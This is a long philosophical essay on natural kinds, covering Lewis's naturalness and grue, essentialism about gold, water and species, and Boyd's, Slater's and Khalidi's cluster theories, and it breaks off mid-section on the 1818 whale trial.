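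Partial similarity is harder to define. Suppose we measure how unlike two things are by adding up the properties that one has and the other lacks, giving more weight to the more natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this proposal on three triangles. The first has three sides of 1 metre, the second has sides of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres, and the third has sides of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Being equilateral is a very natural property, and only the first has it. The first and second may therefore count as less alike than the second and third, although the first pair differ by 1 centimetre on one side and the second pair by 9.

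Lewis also uses natural properties in his account of laws. He takes the laws to be the regularities included in the best system of true statements about the world, which is the system that best combines simplicity and information. But a suitable new word can make any system trivially simple, as in Scorzato's Ξ = 0. In Lewis's version, the word is a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in other worlds, so the single axiom "everything is F" implies the whole system. Lewis excludes F by requiring that the basic words in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties.

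### Green, grue and the length of definitions

Most of the properties we talk about are not perfectly natural, so Lewis needed a way to rank them. In 1986 he proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. This amounts to measuring description length in one particular language, chosen independently of the words people use.

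Suppose that, starting from physics, defining "green" takes 1,000 symbols, defining "blue" takes another 1,000, and defining "examined before t" takes 5,000, since examining something involves a mind. The obvious definition of "grue", "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue", then takes about 12,000 symbols. As Goodman said, speakers whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" in their own terms. But their definition doesn't affect the count, which has to start from the perfectly natural properties rather than from their vocabulary or ours.

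This directly answers Goodman's symmetry argument, because it gives us an objective difference between green and grue, provided that Lewis is right about which properties are fundamental. It does not yet explain why we should expect the next emerald to be green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on how naturalness bears on induction. If properties were projectible to the degree that they are natural, it should take fewer observations to convince us that all emeralds are electrically charged than that all emeralds are green, since being charged is presumably much more natural. It doesn't seem to take fewer. One could instead give higher prior probabilities to more natural hypotheses, and then Bayes's theorem favours green.

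Jade is a problem for several of these proposals. Before the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered in the nineteenth century that the name covers two minerals, nobody had any reason to treat jade differently from turquoise, even though being jade was already the less natural property. If rational confidence follows naturalness, people should have been less confident that all jade can be polished with bamboo than that all turquoise can, for a reason none of them could have known.

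The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta poses a more general challenge by asking why natural properties deserve our attention at all. Someone could rank grue above green and call the properties that rank highly "gratural". If we say that natural properties matter because they make things similar, that person can say that gratural properties make things "grimilar", and ask why similarity matters more than grimilarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this strategy might undermine any claim that something is valuable for its own sake. That seems right, but the challenge still shows how much Lewis assumes. A believer in natural properties can say that only one ranking reflects the world, but can't prove it to someone who follows the other.

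### Reference magnetism

Lewis also used natural properties to explain how words get their meanings. He was responding to an argument by Putnam about what follows if the only requirement on an interpretation of our language is that it makes our best theory true. For example, the true sentence "Rex is a dog" stays true if we reinterpret "Rex" as a name for the Moon and "dog" as a predicate of some set that contains the Moon. If we reshuffle all the objects in the world and reinterpret every name and predicate to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. So nothing would make "dog" refer to dogs rather than to the members of the reshuffled set.

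Adding "and 'dog' refers to dogs" to the theory doesn't help, because a reshuffled interpretation can make that sentence true as well. Lewis replied that we don't have to state or establish the missing requirement. Some things are more eligible to be referred to than others, and the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is. Objects can also be more or less natural. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much easier to refer to, because the density and composition of matter change abruptly where he ends, and nothing changes at the edges of the chunk.

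*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a theory, known as reference magnetism, in which what a word refers to depends on how natural the candidates are as well as on how people use the word. This answers Dorst's objection that past use of "green" fits the grue things as well as the green ones. The green things form a more natural class, so "green" refers to them.

The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. Saul Kripke imagined an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as addition when the sum is below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only worked with small numbers has done nothing that distinguishes adding from what Lewis calls quadding. Lewis answers that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so we should interpret the person as adding unless they go out of their way to do something else.

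If fit plus eligibility were a complete theory of meaning, all our names might refer to things on a distant planet that happened to match our beliefs about Earth slightly better than Earth does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewis's full theory avoids this odd result because it begins with what people believe and want, and then considers their conventions for using sentences. Reference magnetism is most plausible as a way to choose between candidates that our practice leaves open. It still allows people to coin words for unnatural properties, as Goodman did.

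### Cappuccinos and trees

The length of a definition is a good guide to how good a grouping is when one definition contains another. "Tree or teaspoon" takes longer to define than "tree", and it is a worse grouping. Length is much less reliable when we compare definitions that have little in common.

A definition of "tree" in the language of particle physics would be enormous, because it would have to cover cells, wood, growth and all the arrangements of particles that could make up an oak or a palm. A definition of "cappuccino" would be enormous too, since it would need coffee, milk, foam and perhaps the intentions of the person who made it. But once we have "electron", we need only a few symbols to define the class of things that contain exactly seven or exactly nineteen electrons, which includes nitrogen atoms, potassium atoms and oxygen ions that have lost one electron. Judged by the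 length of its definition, this class is far more natural than the class of trees. Yet we can predict that a tree has roots, wood and sap, and can predict very little about how a thing will behave from knowing that it has seven or nineteen electrons.

The philosopher Theodore Sider raised a related problem in 1995. "Green" may have no finite definition in terms of physics, because infinitely many arrangements of particles would make a surface green. The definition of "grue" would then be infinite too, so the two properties would be equally natural if judged by the length of their definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still accept length as a rough guide to naturalness. But length may fail for green and grue, and does fail for trees, so it cannot be what makes everyday groupings good.

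One could measure naturalness differently. Lewis suggested in 1983 that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries, but this would make "tree" and "tree or teaspoon" more natural by the same amount. Other philosophers allow some higher-level properties to be perfectly natural even though lower-level ones determine them. "Tree" might then have a short biological definition. But the list of perfectly natural properties would no longer be a minimal basis for describing the world, and we would need a new way to decide which sciences contribute to the list.

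### Would inquirers find the list?

Even if there is a privileged list, scientists might not discover it. Bas van Fraassen and others have objected that scientists could reason perfectly and reach true theories, yet be wrong about the laws because their basic predicates were not natural enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the mere possibility of error does not rule out knowledge, and that this error would be a remote possibility if natural properties are easier to refer to.

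The first half of this reply is convincing. Whether the second half is depends on what "easier to refer to" means. If it means only that naturalness breaks ties between possible meanings of a word, it doesn't follow that people will introduce words that have natural properties among their tied meanings. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne have proposed a stronger version, on which the more natural a property is, the larger the share of physically possible worlds where somebody refers to it. They would expect intelligent beings elsewhere to be much more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures that have three to five sides, none of them more than one and a half times as long as any other.

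That example is persuasive, but the general claim is partly about psychology and needs separate evidence. Creatures form concepts to suit their needs. For example, the animal that sorted ponds into those 25 to 75 centimetres deep and all others did well even though its concept of depth was poor.

The fundamental facts about mass might be that particular objects have particular masses, such as 3.12 grams, or that one object is twice as massive as another, or as massive as two others put together. Physicists can do the same calculations either way, so their success does not tell us which properties belong on the list of fundamental properties. Lewis thought that scientists discover laws and natural properties together, as physicists did when they posited the colours of quarks. This is a plausible account of how we add candidates to the list, but it doesn't guarantee that different inquirers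 would end up with the same one.

### Sider's structure

Lewis ranked properties and relations. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extended the ranking to every part of language, including words such as "and" and "all", which do not stand for properties of things. He called whatever carves at the joints in this wider sense "structural".

A variant of grue shows why someone might want to say that some quantifiers are better than others. Suppose a language has our colour words but uses the quantifier "schmall", where "schmall emeralds are green" means that emeralds examined before t are green and the rest are not. The word "green" is as natural as ever, but the generalisation makes false predictions from t onwards. To exclude it, we have to say that "all" is better than "schmall". Lewis's measure of naturalness needs a similar claim, because the length of a definition depends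 on which logical words it can use.

Sider holds that at least one of "and" and "or" is structural, and that at least one of "some" and "all" is. He doesn't say which, because we can define each member of a pair using the other and "not". For example, "A or B" means the same as "not both not-A and not-B". He also holds that "structural" is itself structural, and that "necessarily" is not.

Sider holds that belief should aim at carving at the joints as well as at truth, so someone who believes only truths but states them in terms like "grue" is still missing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Dorr and Hawthorne's objection that, if good concepts had value independent of truth, a false belief in natural terms should be better than one in unnatural terms. But a pill that would give you many false beliefs about phone numbers seems preferable to one that would give you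 a single false belief about whether neutrinos have mass.

Some philosophers doubt that a single ranking of properties by naturalness could fill every role that Lewis and Sider want it to. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne say that philosophers are divided between enthusiasts for the notion and people who think it has made metaphysics worse. They recommend asking which of the proposed roles a single ranking could fill together. For instance, the properties that suffice to describe the world completely may not be the ones that give short definitions of everything we easily refer to. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* goes further and reworks Lewis's accounts of laws, reference and other matters so that they do not need perfectly natural properties.

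### Gold and the argument for essences

Essentialists hold that a natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for belonging to it. Most also expect the essence to explain the kind's other typical properties. Their view does not require a ranking of all properties. Locke doubted that science could find such essences, but in the 1970s Kripke and Putnam argued that it already had, with gold as one example.

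1. Speakers attach the word "gold" to certain samples, such as the metal in some coins and rings, and not to a description such as "heavy yellow metal".
2. In any real or imagined situation, the word applies to whatever is the same substance as those samples.
3. Scientists discovered that what makes the samples one substance is that their atoms have 79 protons.
4. Anything whose atoms have a different number of protons is therefore not gold, however much it looks like gold.
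5. So gold necessarily has atomic number 79, although people could learn this only by investigation.

Kripke supported the first step by imagining that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion. If we found this out, we would say that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is yellow and metallic but is not gold. Similarly, if the liquid on Putnam's imagined planet is XYZ, it is not the same substance as our samples, so it is not water, and water is necessarily H₂O.

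The third step assumes more than it seems to. In 1981 the philosopher Nathan Salmon argued that no theory of reference can yield essences unless we add a premise about what it takes to be the same substance. Gold illustrates this. It has only one stable isotope, so almost all natural gold atoms have 79 protons and 118 neutrons. We therefore can't learn from samples whether being the same substance requires the same number of protons alone, or of neutrons as well. We have to decide which shared properties matter, and that was our original question about kinds.

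Atomic number still has a strong claim to be the right answer. A neutral atom with 79 protons has 79 electrons, and their arrangement largely determines how gold bonds and reacts. Atomic number even helps explain gold's colour, because the large charge of the nucleus makes some electrons move so fast that relativistic effects shift their energies, and the metal absorbs blue light. The boundary is also sharp, since no element lies between gold, with 79 protons, and mercury, with 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about chlorine and argon, and lists the absence of intermediate cases as one suggested mark of a natural kind, since otherwise it might be up to us where to draw the line.

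Even gold's essence, its atomic number, explains the metal's familiar properties only together with facts about how many atoms there are and how they are arranged. A single gold atom has no melting point, and very small particles of gold suspended in water can look red.

### Isotopes, water and minerals

Gold-198 has 79 protons and 119 neutrons. It reacts like ordinary gold, but half of any sample turns into mercury in less than three days. Chemists classify it as gold, though a jeweller might reasonably classify it differently. Chemists have a good reason to sort atoms by protons, because the number of neutrons makes little difference to the chemical behaviour of most elements. Nuclear engineers care much more about the number of neutrons, such as whether a uranium atom has 143 or 146.

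Hydrogen is the hardest case, because one neutron roughly doubles the mass of the atom. Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, freezes at 3.8 °C and is poisonous to mammals if it makes up enough of the water in their bodies. Joseph LaPorte has argued that nothing in earlier usage settled whether heavy water was water, so scientists made a decision when they said it was. Robin Hendry replies that chemists were interested in chemical behaviour all along, and that nuclear charge mainly determines that behaviour. This reply works well for the elements in general, but it gives chemists' interests a role in selecting the essence, even if the facts about protons do not depend on anyone's interests.

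Pure liquid water is more than a collection of H₂O molecules. At any moment, about two molecules in every billion have split into ions, which let pure water conduct a little electricity. The molecules also attract one another through hydrogen bonds that constantly break and re-form, and without these bonds water would boil far below room temperature. A single H₂O molecule does none of this. An essentialist can say that water is whatever forms when many H₂O molecules come together. This seems a reasonable amendment, and it means that the essence of water includes a process as well as an ingredient.

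Everyday usage fits the theory less well. Weak tea contains a larger proportion of H₂O than sea water does, but we call sea water a kind of water and don't usually call tea one. The essentialist may reply that chemical composition, rather than everyday usage, determines what water is, but then the everyday word "water" does not straightforwardly refer to the natural kind.

Many minerals don't even have sharp boundaries. Olivine contains magnesium and iron in continuously varying proportions. Mineralogists call it forsterite if magnesium predominates and fayalite if iron does. A crystal with 51% magnesium is much more like one with 49% than like one with 99%, but this rule groups it with the latter. The extremes do differ chemically, but mineralogists chose where to divide them.

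### Why species do not fit

Tigers share stripes, anatomy and behaviour, and their genes help explain all of these. But even a stretch of DNA that every living tiger has and no other animal has would not be an essence, because it would be neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger. If a tigress gave birth to a cub with a mutation there, the cub would still be a tiger. If animals with the same sequence evolved independently on another planet, most biologists would not count them as tigers, because they would have a different ancestry.

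Gradual evolution adds a second difficulty. The ancestors of tigers were not tigers, but no mother of one species gave birth to a cub of another. Each generation closely resembled the one before it, so we would have to choose any precise point at which the species began. Species also need variation to evolve by natural selection, which has nothing to act on if all the members are alike in every respect that matters.

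Some essentialists answer that the essence of a species is its ancestry. Ancestry may be a condition for membership, but it is a relation to other animals rather than an internal property, and by itself it doesn't explain why tigers, for example, have stripes. Michael Devitt defends internal essences by arguing that only something inside tigers could explain this. Each tiger's stripes do have an internal cause, but it doesn't follow that all tigers share the same one, or that an animal without it would not be a tiger. Many philosophers have therefore replaced species essences with clusters of properties held together by causes such as inheritance.

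### Children's belief in essences

People seem to expect hidden essences long before they learn any chemistry. In 1986 the psychologists Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman published an experiment in which four-year-olds looked at sets of three pictures. For one set, an experimenter told them that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that a dolphin comes up to the surface. The third picture showed a shark that looked much more like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish. The children had to say how the shark breathes.

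Across the sets, the children followed the category rather than the appearance about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Children who had not heard the facts about the first two animals did no better than chance, so the children who had heard them were not just relying on what they already knew. The effect also appeared when the matching animals had different names with the same meaning, such as "puppy" and "baby dog". In other experiments, four-year-olds heard about a calf that grew up among pigs, and most expected it to moo.

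These results show that young children think a category can matter more than appearances. It is less clear that they believe in essences. Michael Strevens has argued that children might assume only that something about being a cow causes mooing, without supposing that one hidden property makes an animal a cow and causes all its other features. This weaker assumption would explain many of the same answers.

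People also attribute essences to categories that have none. *childhood essentialism* (2025) classes this habit as a cognitive bias, a fact about how people think rather than how the world is, and gives the example of treating the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable.

This weakens one part of the case for essences. Kripke and Putnam relied on our judgments about imagined cases, such as the judgment that XYZ is not water. If people are disposed from early childhood to look for a hidden nature behind appearances, they would tend to make this judgment whether or not water had an essence. The judgment is therefore poor evidence that water has one. It is better evidence about the meaning of "water", which depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, but even there the results are mixed. When researchers have put similar cases to people, many have agreed both that the liquid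 is water in one sense and that it is not truly water in another.

The case for atomic number depends much less on intuition, since chemists can measure how much of an element's behaviour it explains. Quine might add that a tendency to look for hidden causes would hardly have survived if it never led to true predictions. That would support the view that many categories have hidden causes, as tigers and gold do. It would not show that all members of a category share the same hidden cause, and tigers probably do not.

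## Kinds as clusters of properties held together by causes

In the late 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties held together by causes, with no essence. On this view, tigers form a kind because stripes, a certain anatomy and certain habits usually occur together, and because processes such as inheritance and interbreeding keep them together. Boyd called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes the processes that keep a body's temperature or blood sugar roughly steady.

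Philosophers of language had already suggested that a word like "game" applies to whatever has enough features from a list, none of them essential. Ian Hacking doubted that such groupings could be natural kinds, because he thought that people, not nature, decide together which things belong to the same family. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, replied that in many clusters the unity is "mainly causal rather than conceptual". For example, people did not cause stripes and claws to occur together in tigers, though they may have noticed that tigers resemble one another. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed the theory as the best recent contribution to the subject, though he resisted applying natural kinds to kinds of people.

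### What the theory claims

Boyd's theory has five main parts.

1. The members of a kind share a cluster of properties that often occur together, though not always.
2. Something causes them to occur together. Some of the properties may tend to bring about the others, or an underlying mechanism may produce them, or both.
3. No single property in the cluster has to be present in every member. Scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms matter for membership, and how much.
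4. The kind can have vague boundaries. Some things have part of the cluster, and no fact settles whether they belong.
5. The cluster and its mechanisms can change over time while the kind remains the same kind.

The second part is meant to exclude coincidences. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) repeats Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times in a row. Watching the first fifty spins gives someone who knows the wheel is unbiased no reason to bet on red for the next one, even though red will come up. The presence of Boyd's mechanism is supposed to distinguish a kind from this run of reds.

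### Why clusters support induction

A simple model shows how much we can learn from an imperfect cluster. Suppose each of five properties is present in 90% of a kind's members and in 10% of other things. The properties are also independent given membership, meaning that once we know whether a thing is a member, learning whether it has one property doesn't change the chance that it has another. The table gives the chance that a thing has one more of these properties after we have seen some of them, for a common kind and a rare one.

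| Properties seen so far | Half of all things are members | One thing in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11% |
| One | 82% | 17% |
| Two | 89% | 46% |
| Three | 90% | 80% |

For the common kind, seeing the first property raises the probability of membership from 50% to 90%. The chance of a second property is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Seeing both raises the probability of membership to about 98.8%, so the chance of a third is close to 90%, which is what it would be if membership were certain. When members are rare, we need to see more properties before we can predict well, which is one reason to prefer kinds whose members share many properties.

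In this model, no single property is required for membership. Each property present multiplies the odds of membership by nine, and each one absent divides them by nine. For the common kind, the odds are 729 to 1 that a thing with any four of the five properties is a member. Only 59% of members have all five, so a definition that required the full set would exclude about two in five members.

The model also gives an answer to Hacking. Only about 8% of things have two or three of the five properties, and the rest have nearly all of them or nearly none. If the five properties occurred independently, each in half of all things, about 63% would have two or three. The clustering leaves a gap in the middle whose position doesn't depend on anyone's agreement.

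These predictions assume that the properties will go on clustering as they have. We could replace all five with counterparts that switch at t, as grue does, and the records made before t would show the same clustering. Khalidi accepts that a whole set of such properties might cluster as well as ours if we adjusted them to compensate for one another, and he suspects that this problem has no satisfactory answer. Boyd's mechanisms don't provide one, because we know only by induction that they will continue to work.

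### The accommodation thesis

Boyd also had a more general view, the accommodation thesis, on which kinds are natural because referring to them fits our inferences to the causal structure of the world. He argued for this from a problem in Locke. Suppose that every sample of a substance we have tested dissolves in acid because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think it has a similar structure. If we drew the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, we have no reason to think so. To make successful inductions, we therefore have to base our definitions of categories partly on how the world is.

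How closely a category's definition should follow the world, rather than convention, depends on what we use the category for. In Boyd's examples, the definition of "gene" should contain little convention, because biologists use the category to predict and explain, while the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely arbitrary. The definition of "legally married in New York State" is a mixture, since it involves both consent, which matters to psychological explanation, and conventional rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy.

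The thesis concerns the fit between causal structure and somebody's practice of making inferences, so human interests enter into it from the start. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Boyd's kinds as products of an interplay between our interests in classifying and the state of nature. In his last paper on the subject, from 2021, Boyd even called natural kinds "mind-dependent social constructions". Whether this view is compatible with realism depends on the role those interests play.

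Boyd also said in that paper that not all natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, had already argued that property clusters should explain what some natural kinds consist of, not define what a natural kind is. This seems the best way to combine Boyd's two ideas. Accommodation makes a category natural, and a cluster with a mechanism is one of the things in the world that can be accommodated. A natural kind without a mechanism would then refute only the claim that every natural kind is such a cluster.

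### How a species holds together

Boyd's main examples are biological species, which lack the sort of essence that gold may have. Several mechanisms help keep the properties of tigers together.

When a young male tiger leaves its birthplace and mates elsewhere, it spreads its genes, which slows the divergence of neighbouring populations. Tigers hardly ever breed with other cats in the wild, so their traits do not mix with those of leopards. Even tiger populations that never meet, such as those in Siberia and Sumatra, have inherited copies of the same genes from common ancestors, and most of these genes have changed little.

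Some combinations of traits are also hard to break up because the same early steps in an embryo's growth affect many organs. A mutation that alters one of those steps often harms several organs at once, and the embryo may not survive. Natural selection can also preserve a trait, such as camouflage in tigers, if tigers with poorer camouflage catch less prey.

A white tiger lacks the usual orange coat but has most of the cluster and the same ancestry, so Boyd's theory counts it as a tiger. A liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress, has features of both parents, and the theory allows that there may be no answer to which species it belongs to. Boyd did not regard such vagueness as a defect. New species usually form through intermediate populations, and a definition that assigned every animal clearly to one species would hide this.

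The theory can also exclude the imagined animals on another planet that share tigers' DNA but not their ancestry, because Boyd counts the mechanisms as part of what defines the kind.

### Ants, moths and fruit flies

Members of the same species can differ greatly. In 2005 Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected that Boyd's theory overemphasizes similarity and cannot account for species with several forms. A queen ant usually has wings when she leaves to mate and then lays eggs for years, while a worker never has wings and in most species does not mate. The worker may look and behave more like workers of a related species than like its own queen. A caterpillar differs even more from the butterfly it becomes.

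Robert Wilson, Matthew Barker and Ingo Brigandt replied in 2007 that mechanisms and basic causal properties matter more than surface properties. In many ant species, for example, a female larva can become a queen or a worker, depending partly on how she is fed. A worker and a queen may therefore share the property of turning into a queen if well fed as a larva, although only one of them did. This reply is reasonable, but membership no longer makes the visible properties independent of one another, since even when we know an ant's species, we can still infer from its wings that it is not a worker. The reply also makes the kind depend more on its mechanisms, so the theory needs a clear account of what a mechanism is.

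A lineage can also keep its identity while its typical properties change. In the early nineteenth century nearly all the peppered moths around Manchester were pale. By the end of the century nearly all were black, because soot had darkened the trees and birds could easily see pale moths against them. Biologists count both populations as the same species. Boyd can say that the cluster changed while the kind persisted, which is convincing for a change of colour. But over a hundred million years, descent can continue without a break while almost every property changes. If descent alone preserved the kind, the kind would include creatures with very little in common. If similarity matters too, the theory needs a limit on how much a kind can change. The limit may not have to be exact, since vagueness is part of the theory, but neither the cluster nor the mechanism supplies even a rough one.

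Slater goes further and argues that some useful clusters have no homeostatic mechanism. Suppose a species of bird lives where most seeds are either large or small, so birds with medium beaks tend to starve. Selection is then splitting the species. But the split may take thousands of years, so an ecologist who studies the birds for a decade can rely on their shared properties throughout.

The fruit fly species *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are a harder example. Biologists at first thought them physically identical, but the two do not normally interbreed. Their genus also seems to be a kind, with its own typical properties, and interbreeding cannot hold those properties together across separate species. The flies are alike largely because they inherited the same traits and nothing has changed those traits since.

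A defender of Boyd can answer that inheritance is a mechanism, since it copies traits from one generation to the next. Slater thinks this makes the theory trivial, because inheritance also passes on the new variants that selection works with, so it would count as a stabilising mechanism only when traits stayed the same. Slater seems right that copying is not homeostasis. A thermostat corrects the temperature when a room gets too cold, but copying does nothing to restore a trait that has changed. The fruit flies are therefore a problem for Boyd's appeal to homeostatic mechanisms, but not for the weaker claim that clusters have causes, since copying helps explain why the flies are alike.

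### Where does a mechanism begin and end?

If mechanisms define kinds, scientists should split a category when they find two mechanisms behind it and merge two categories when they find only one. For instance, if psychiatrists discovered that schizophrenia had two mechanisms, they should recognise two disorders. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, objects that convention partly determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, distinguish three difficulties in Craver's argument.

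The mechanism has no obvious boundary. An embryologist explaining how tigers get their stripes will describe genes and skin cells, while an evolutionary biologist explaining why tigers have kept their stripes will include the forest and the prey. Both describe real causes of the same trait, and Craver holds that nothing in nature marks one set as the complete mechanism.

We can also describe a mechanism in more or less detail. Human sex differences depend mainly on the X and Y chromosomes, while in many reptiles the temperature of the eggs determines whether they hatch as males or females. These mechanisms are different when described closely, but the same if we say only that something early in development starts the embryo on one of two paths. Khalidi uses this example to show that "male" and "female" may be good kinds across many species without a common mechanism.

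Mechanisms and clusters do not always match one to one. Advanced syphilis, for example, may damage the heart in one patient and the nervous system in another. There is good reason to classify these cases as one disease when trying to prevent infection, but separately when trying to repair the damage. This also challenges recent work such as *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), which argues that the bodily processes underlying a disease are mechanisms that keep its symptoms, course and response to treatment together. This approach may well be right for many diseases, but we still have to decide which stage of the process defines the disease.

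Craver adds that the theory risks being circular. On Boyd's account, the liver cells of two people belong to the same kind because the same type of mechanism maintains their properties. But to say when two mechanisms are of the same type, we need an account of kinds of mechanism. If we appeal to a further mechanism, the question arises again. Slater grants that the regress might end at something with an essence, such as a molecule, but sees no reason to think it always will, since the parts of living things are often as varied as the wholes.

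These arguments show that the causes alone may support several classifications, so pointing to "the mechanism" will not always settle a dispute about whether to split a category. This doesn't make the causes themselves conventional, since syphilis does the same damage whatever a doctor wants to explain.

### Slater's stable clusters

Slater proposes keeping the clusters and dropping the requirement of a mechanism. Induction depends on the clustering being stable, and a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Slater imagines a guest room with a thermostat and unreliable wiring. The thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism whenever it has power, but the guests cannot count on the temperature. A robot could switch the thermostat back on each time it failed, but then the guests would have to rely on the robot.

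Slater proposes that the properties of a kind have "cliquish stability", meaning that finding some of them together makes it likely that the rest are there too. If Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim form a clique, then seeing the first three at a shopping centre makes it likely that the other two are there, however soon they all leave. Members of a kind don't have to keep the same properties over time, since a caterpillar loses most of its visible properties and still belongs to a good kind.

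More exactly, let C be a cluster and let C₁, C₂ and so on be smaller groups of its properties. C is cliquishly stable if, for many of these groups, a thing that has the group probably has C, and this would still be so if p were true. Here p stands for any supposition that meets three conditions:

- it is consistent with the probable connections between the smaller groups and C;
- it is consistent with the laws of nature;
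- it is relevant to the field of inquiry.

The connections must also survive several such suppositions made one after another. In the numerical example, we could count a thing as having the cluster if it has at least four of the five properties. With the common kind, about 46% of all things have the cluster, but among things that have a given three of the properties, about 99% do. The cluster is stable only if this second percentage also stays high under the relevant suppositions.

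The last condition lets different sciences require different degrees of stability. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, anthropologists believe that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the variant for type B. Different people might have crossed if a winter twelve thousand years ago had been warmer, but that possibility doesn't matter to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient would have reacted differently to an earlier transfusion.

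Slater's account easily accommodates the birds and the fruit flies, and it explains why prediction works without requiring us to find a mechanism first. The philosopher Peter Lipton had already made a similar point about essences. He asked why a world should be easier to know by induction if essences hold properties together than if the properties are simply stable, with no further explanation.

The account is weaker when we want to extend a cluster to new properties. Suppose that patients in two cities have the same stable set of symptoms, and a new drug cures the patients in the first city. The symptoms alone give us some reason to expect the drug to work in the second. We would have much more reason if we knew that the same infection caused the symptoms in both cities, and much less if we knew that the causes were different. Onishi and Serpico argue on similar grounds that Slater's theory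 cannot account for some of the inductions scientists make, because these rely on beliefs about an underlying process. Slater can reply that finding the cause is good evidence about which properties will cluster, and that evidence for a kind need not be part of its definition. This answers the objection about prediction, but it does not explain why the cause is such good evidence. The account also explains less, as Khalidi notes, because we cannot tell from a stable correlation which properties are responsible for the others.

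### Khalidi's nodes in causal networks

Khalidi also holds that causes connect a kind's properties, but he allows the connections to take any form. One property may cause several others, or cause a second that causes a third, or two properties may sustain each other in a loop. We can draw such a network as a graph, with a point for each property and an arrow from each cause to its effect. On this view, a natural kind is a node, meaning a point or small group of points from which many arrows lead, in a pattern that recurs in the world.

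In a simple example, beryllium's atomic number helps determine its melting point, density and rigidity. As with gold, the effects also depend on background conditions, and beryllium is rigid only within a certain temperature range. Boyd's clusters are a special case of this scheme, in which the network includes a mechanism that maintains the properties.

The scheme also covers species. A giraffe's long neck and patterned coat both depend on its DNA, and the neck does not cause the coat. Giraffes have similar DNA because they inherited copies of it from common ancestors. Khalidi counts this copying as a causal process, so the fruit flies are no longer a problem.

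Critics have objected that the theory admits too many kinds, since any property that regularly causes just one other would qualify. Khalidi accepts this consequence but thinks such kinds are uncommon, because properties that have one effect usually have several. Others say it admits too few, and Ereshefsky and Reydon point to a scheme for classifying bacteria that aims at stable, clearly defined groups without looking for their causes. Olivier Lemeire replied in 2021 that even the scientists who use this scheme call it pragmatic and arbitrary, in which case it was never meant to identify natural kinds. This is a fair reply for the bacteria, but a defender of Khalidi couldn't use it for every successful category without a known cause.

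Camillo, in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, adopts Khalidi's approach because it keeps the benefits of Boyd's theory while avoiding problems such as Craver's. Onishi and Serpico disagree, arguing that causal graphs bring the dependence on interests back. This could happen through the choice of variables. If we treat "metallic" as a single variable, we will draw one arrow to it from an element's atomic number, but if we separate it into shininess, conductivity and malleability, we will draw three. How connected a node is therefore depends partly on how we divide up its effects, and we could make an unimportant property look like a major node by dividing its few effects finely enough. Khalidi needs some prior view about which variables to use, and causation alone does not provide one.

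### What electrons decide

Electrons are the case that best separates Slater's view from Khalidi's. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin. Nobody knows of any cause that makes these properties occur together, and there may be none if electrons are fundamental.

Khalidi admits that the causal theory does not fully account for such particles, but points out that their basic properties cause the rest of what they do. An electron's charge makes it attract protons and swerve in an electric field. The electron is still a node with many effects, then, and chains of causes may have to end somewhere.

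This reply explains only some of the inferences that physicists make about electrons. A physicist who finds that a particle's mass and charge match an electron's can infer its spin. Neither the mass nor the charge causes the spin, and no known mechanism produces all three. The inference works because every particle with that mass and charge has the same spin. It is as reliable as any induction in science, and it goes from some properties in a cluster to another, as Slater's account describes.

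Physicists have not found a cause that unites the properties of electrons, yet electrons are as clear an example of a natural kind as we have. Such a cause therefore cannot be a requirement for being a natural kind. Physicists might still discover one, which would bring electrons fully within Khalidi's theory, but they did not need it to treat electrons as a kind.

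## Pluralism, conventionalism and the role of interests

Khalidi's causal networks depend on which variables we choose, and Craver thinks convention partly determines where a mechanism ends. In both cases, our interests affect how we group things. They might only draw our attention to some of the many groupings that exist anyway, or they might be part of what makes a grouping a kind.

### Whales, fish and onions

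In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish, because a merchant had refused to pay the fish oil inspection fee on whale oil. The trial, which Najafi and Burnett (2007) discuss in *Cutting the World at Its Joints*, took place after anatomists had begun to reclassify animals by their internal organs. The jury decided that whale oil was fish oil.

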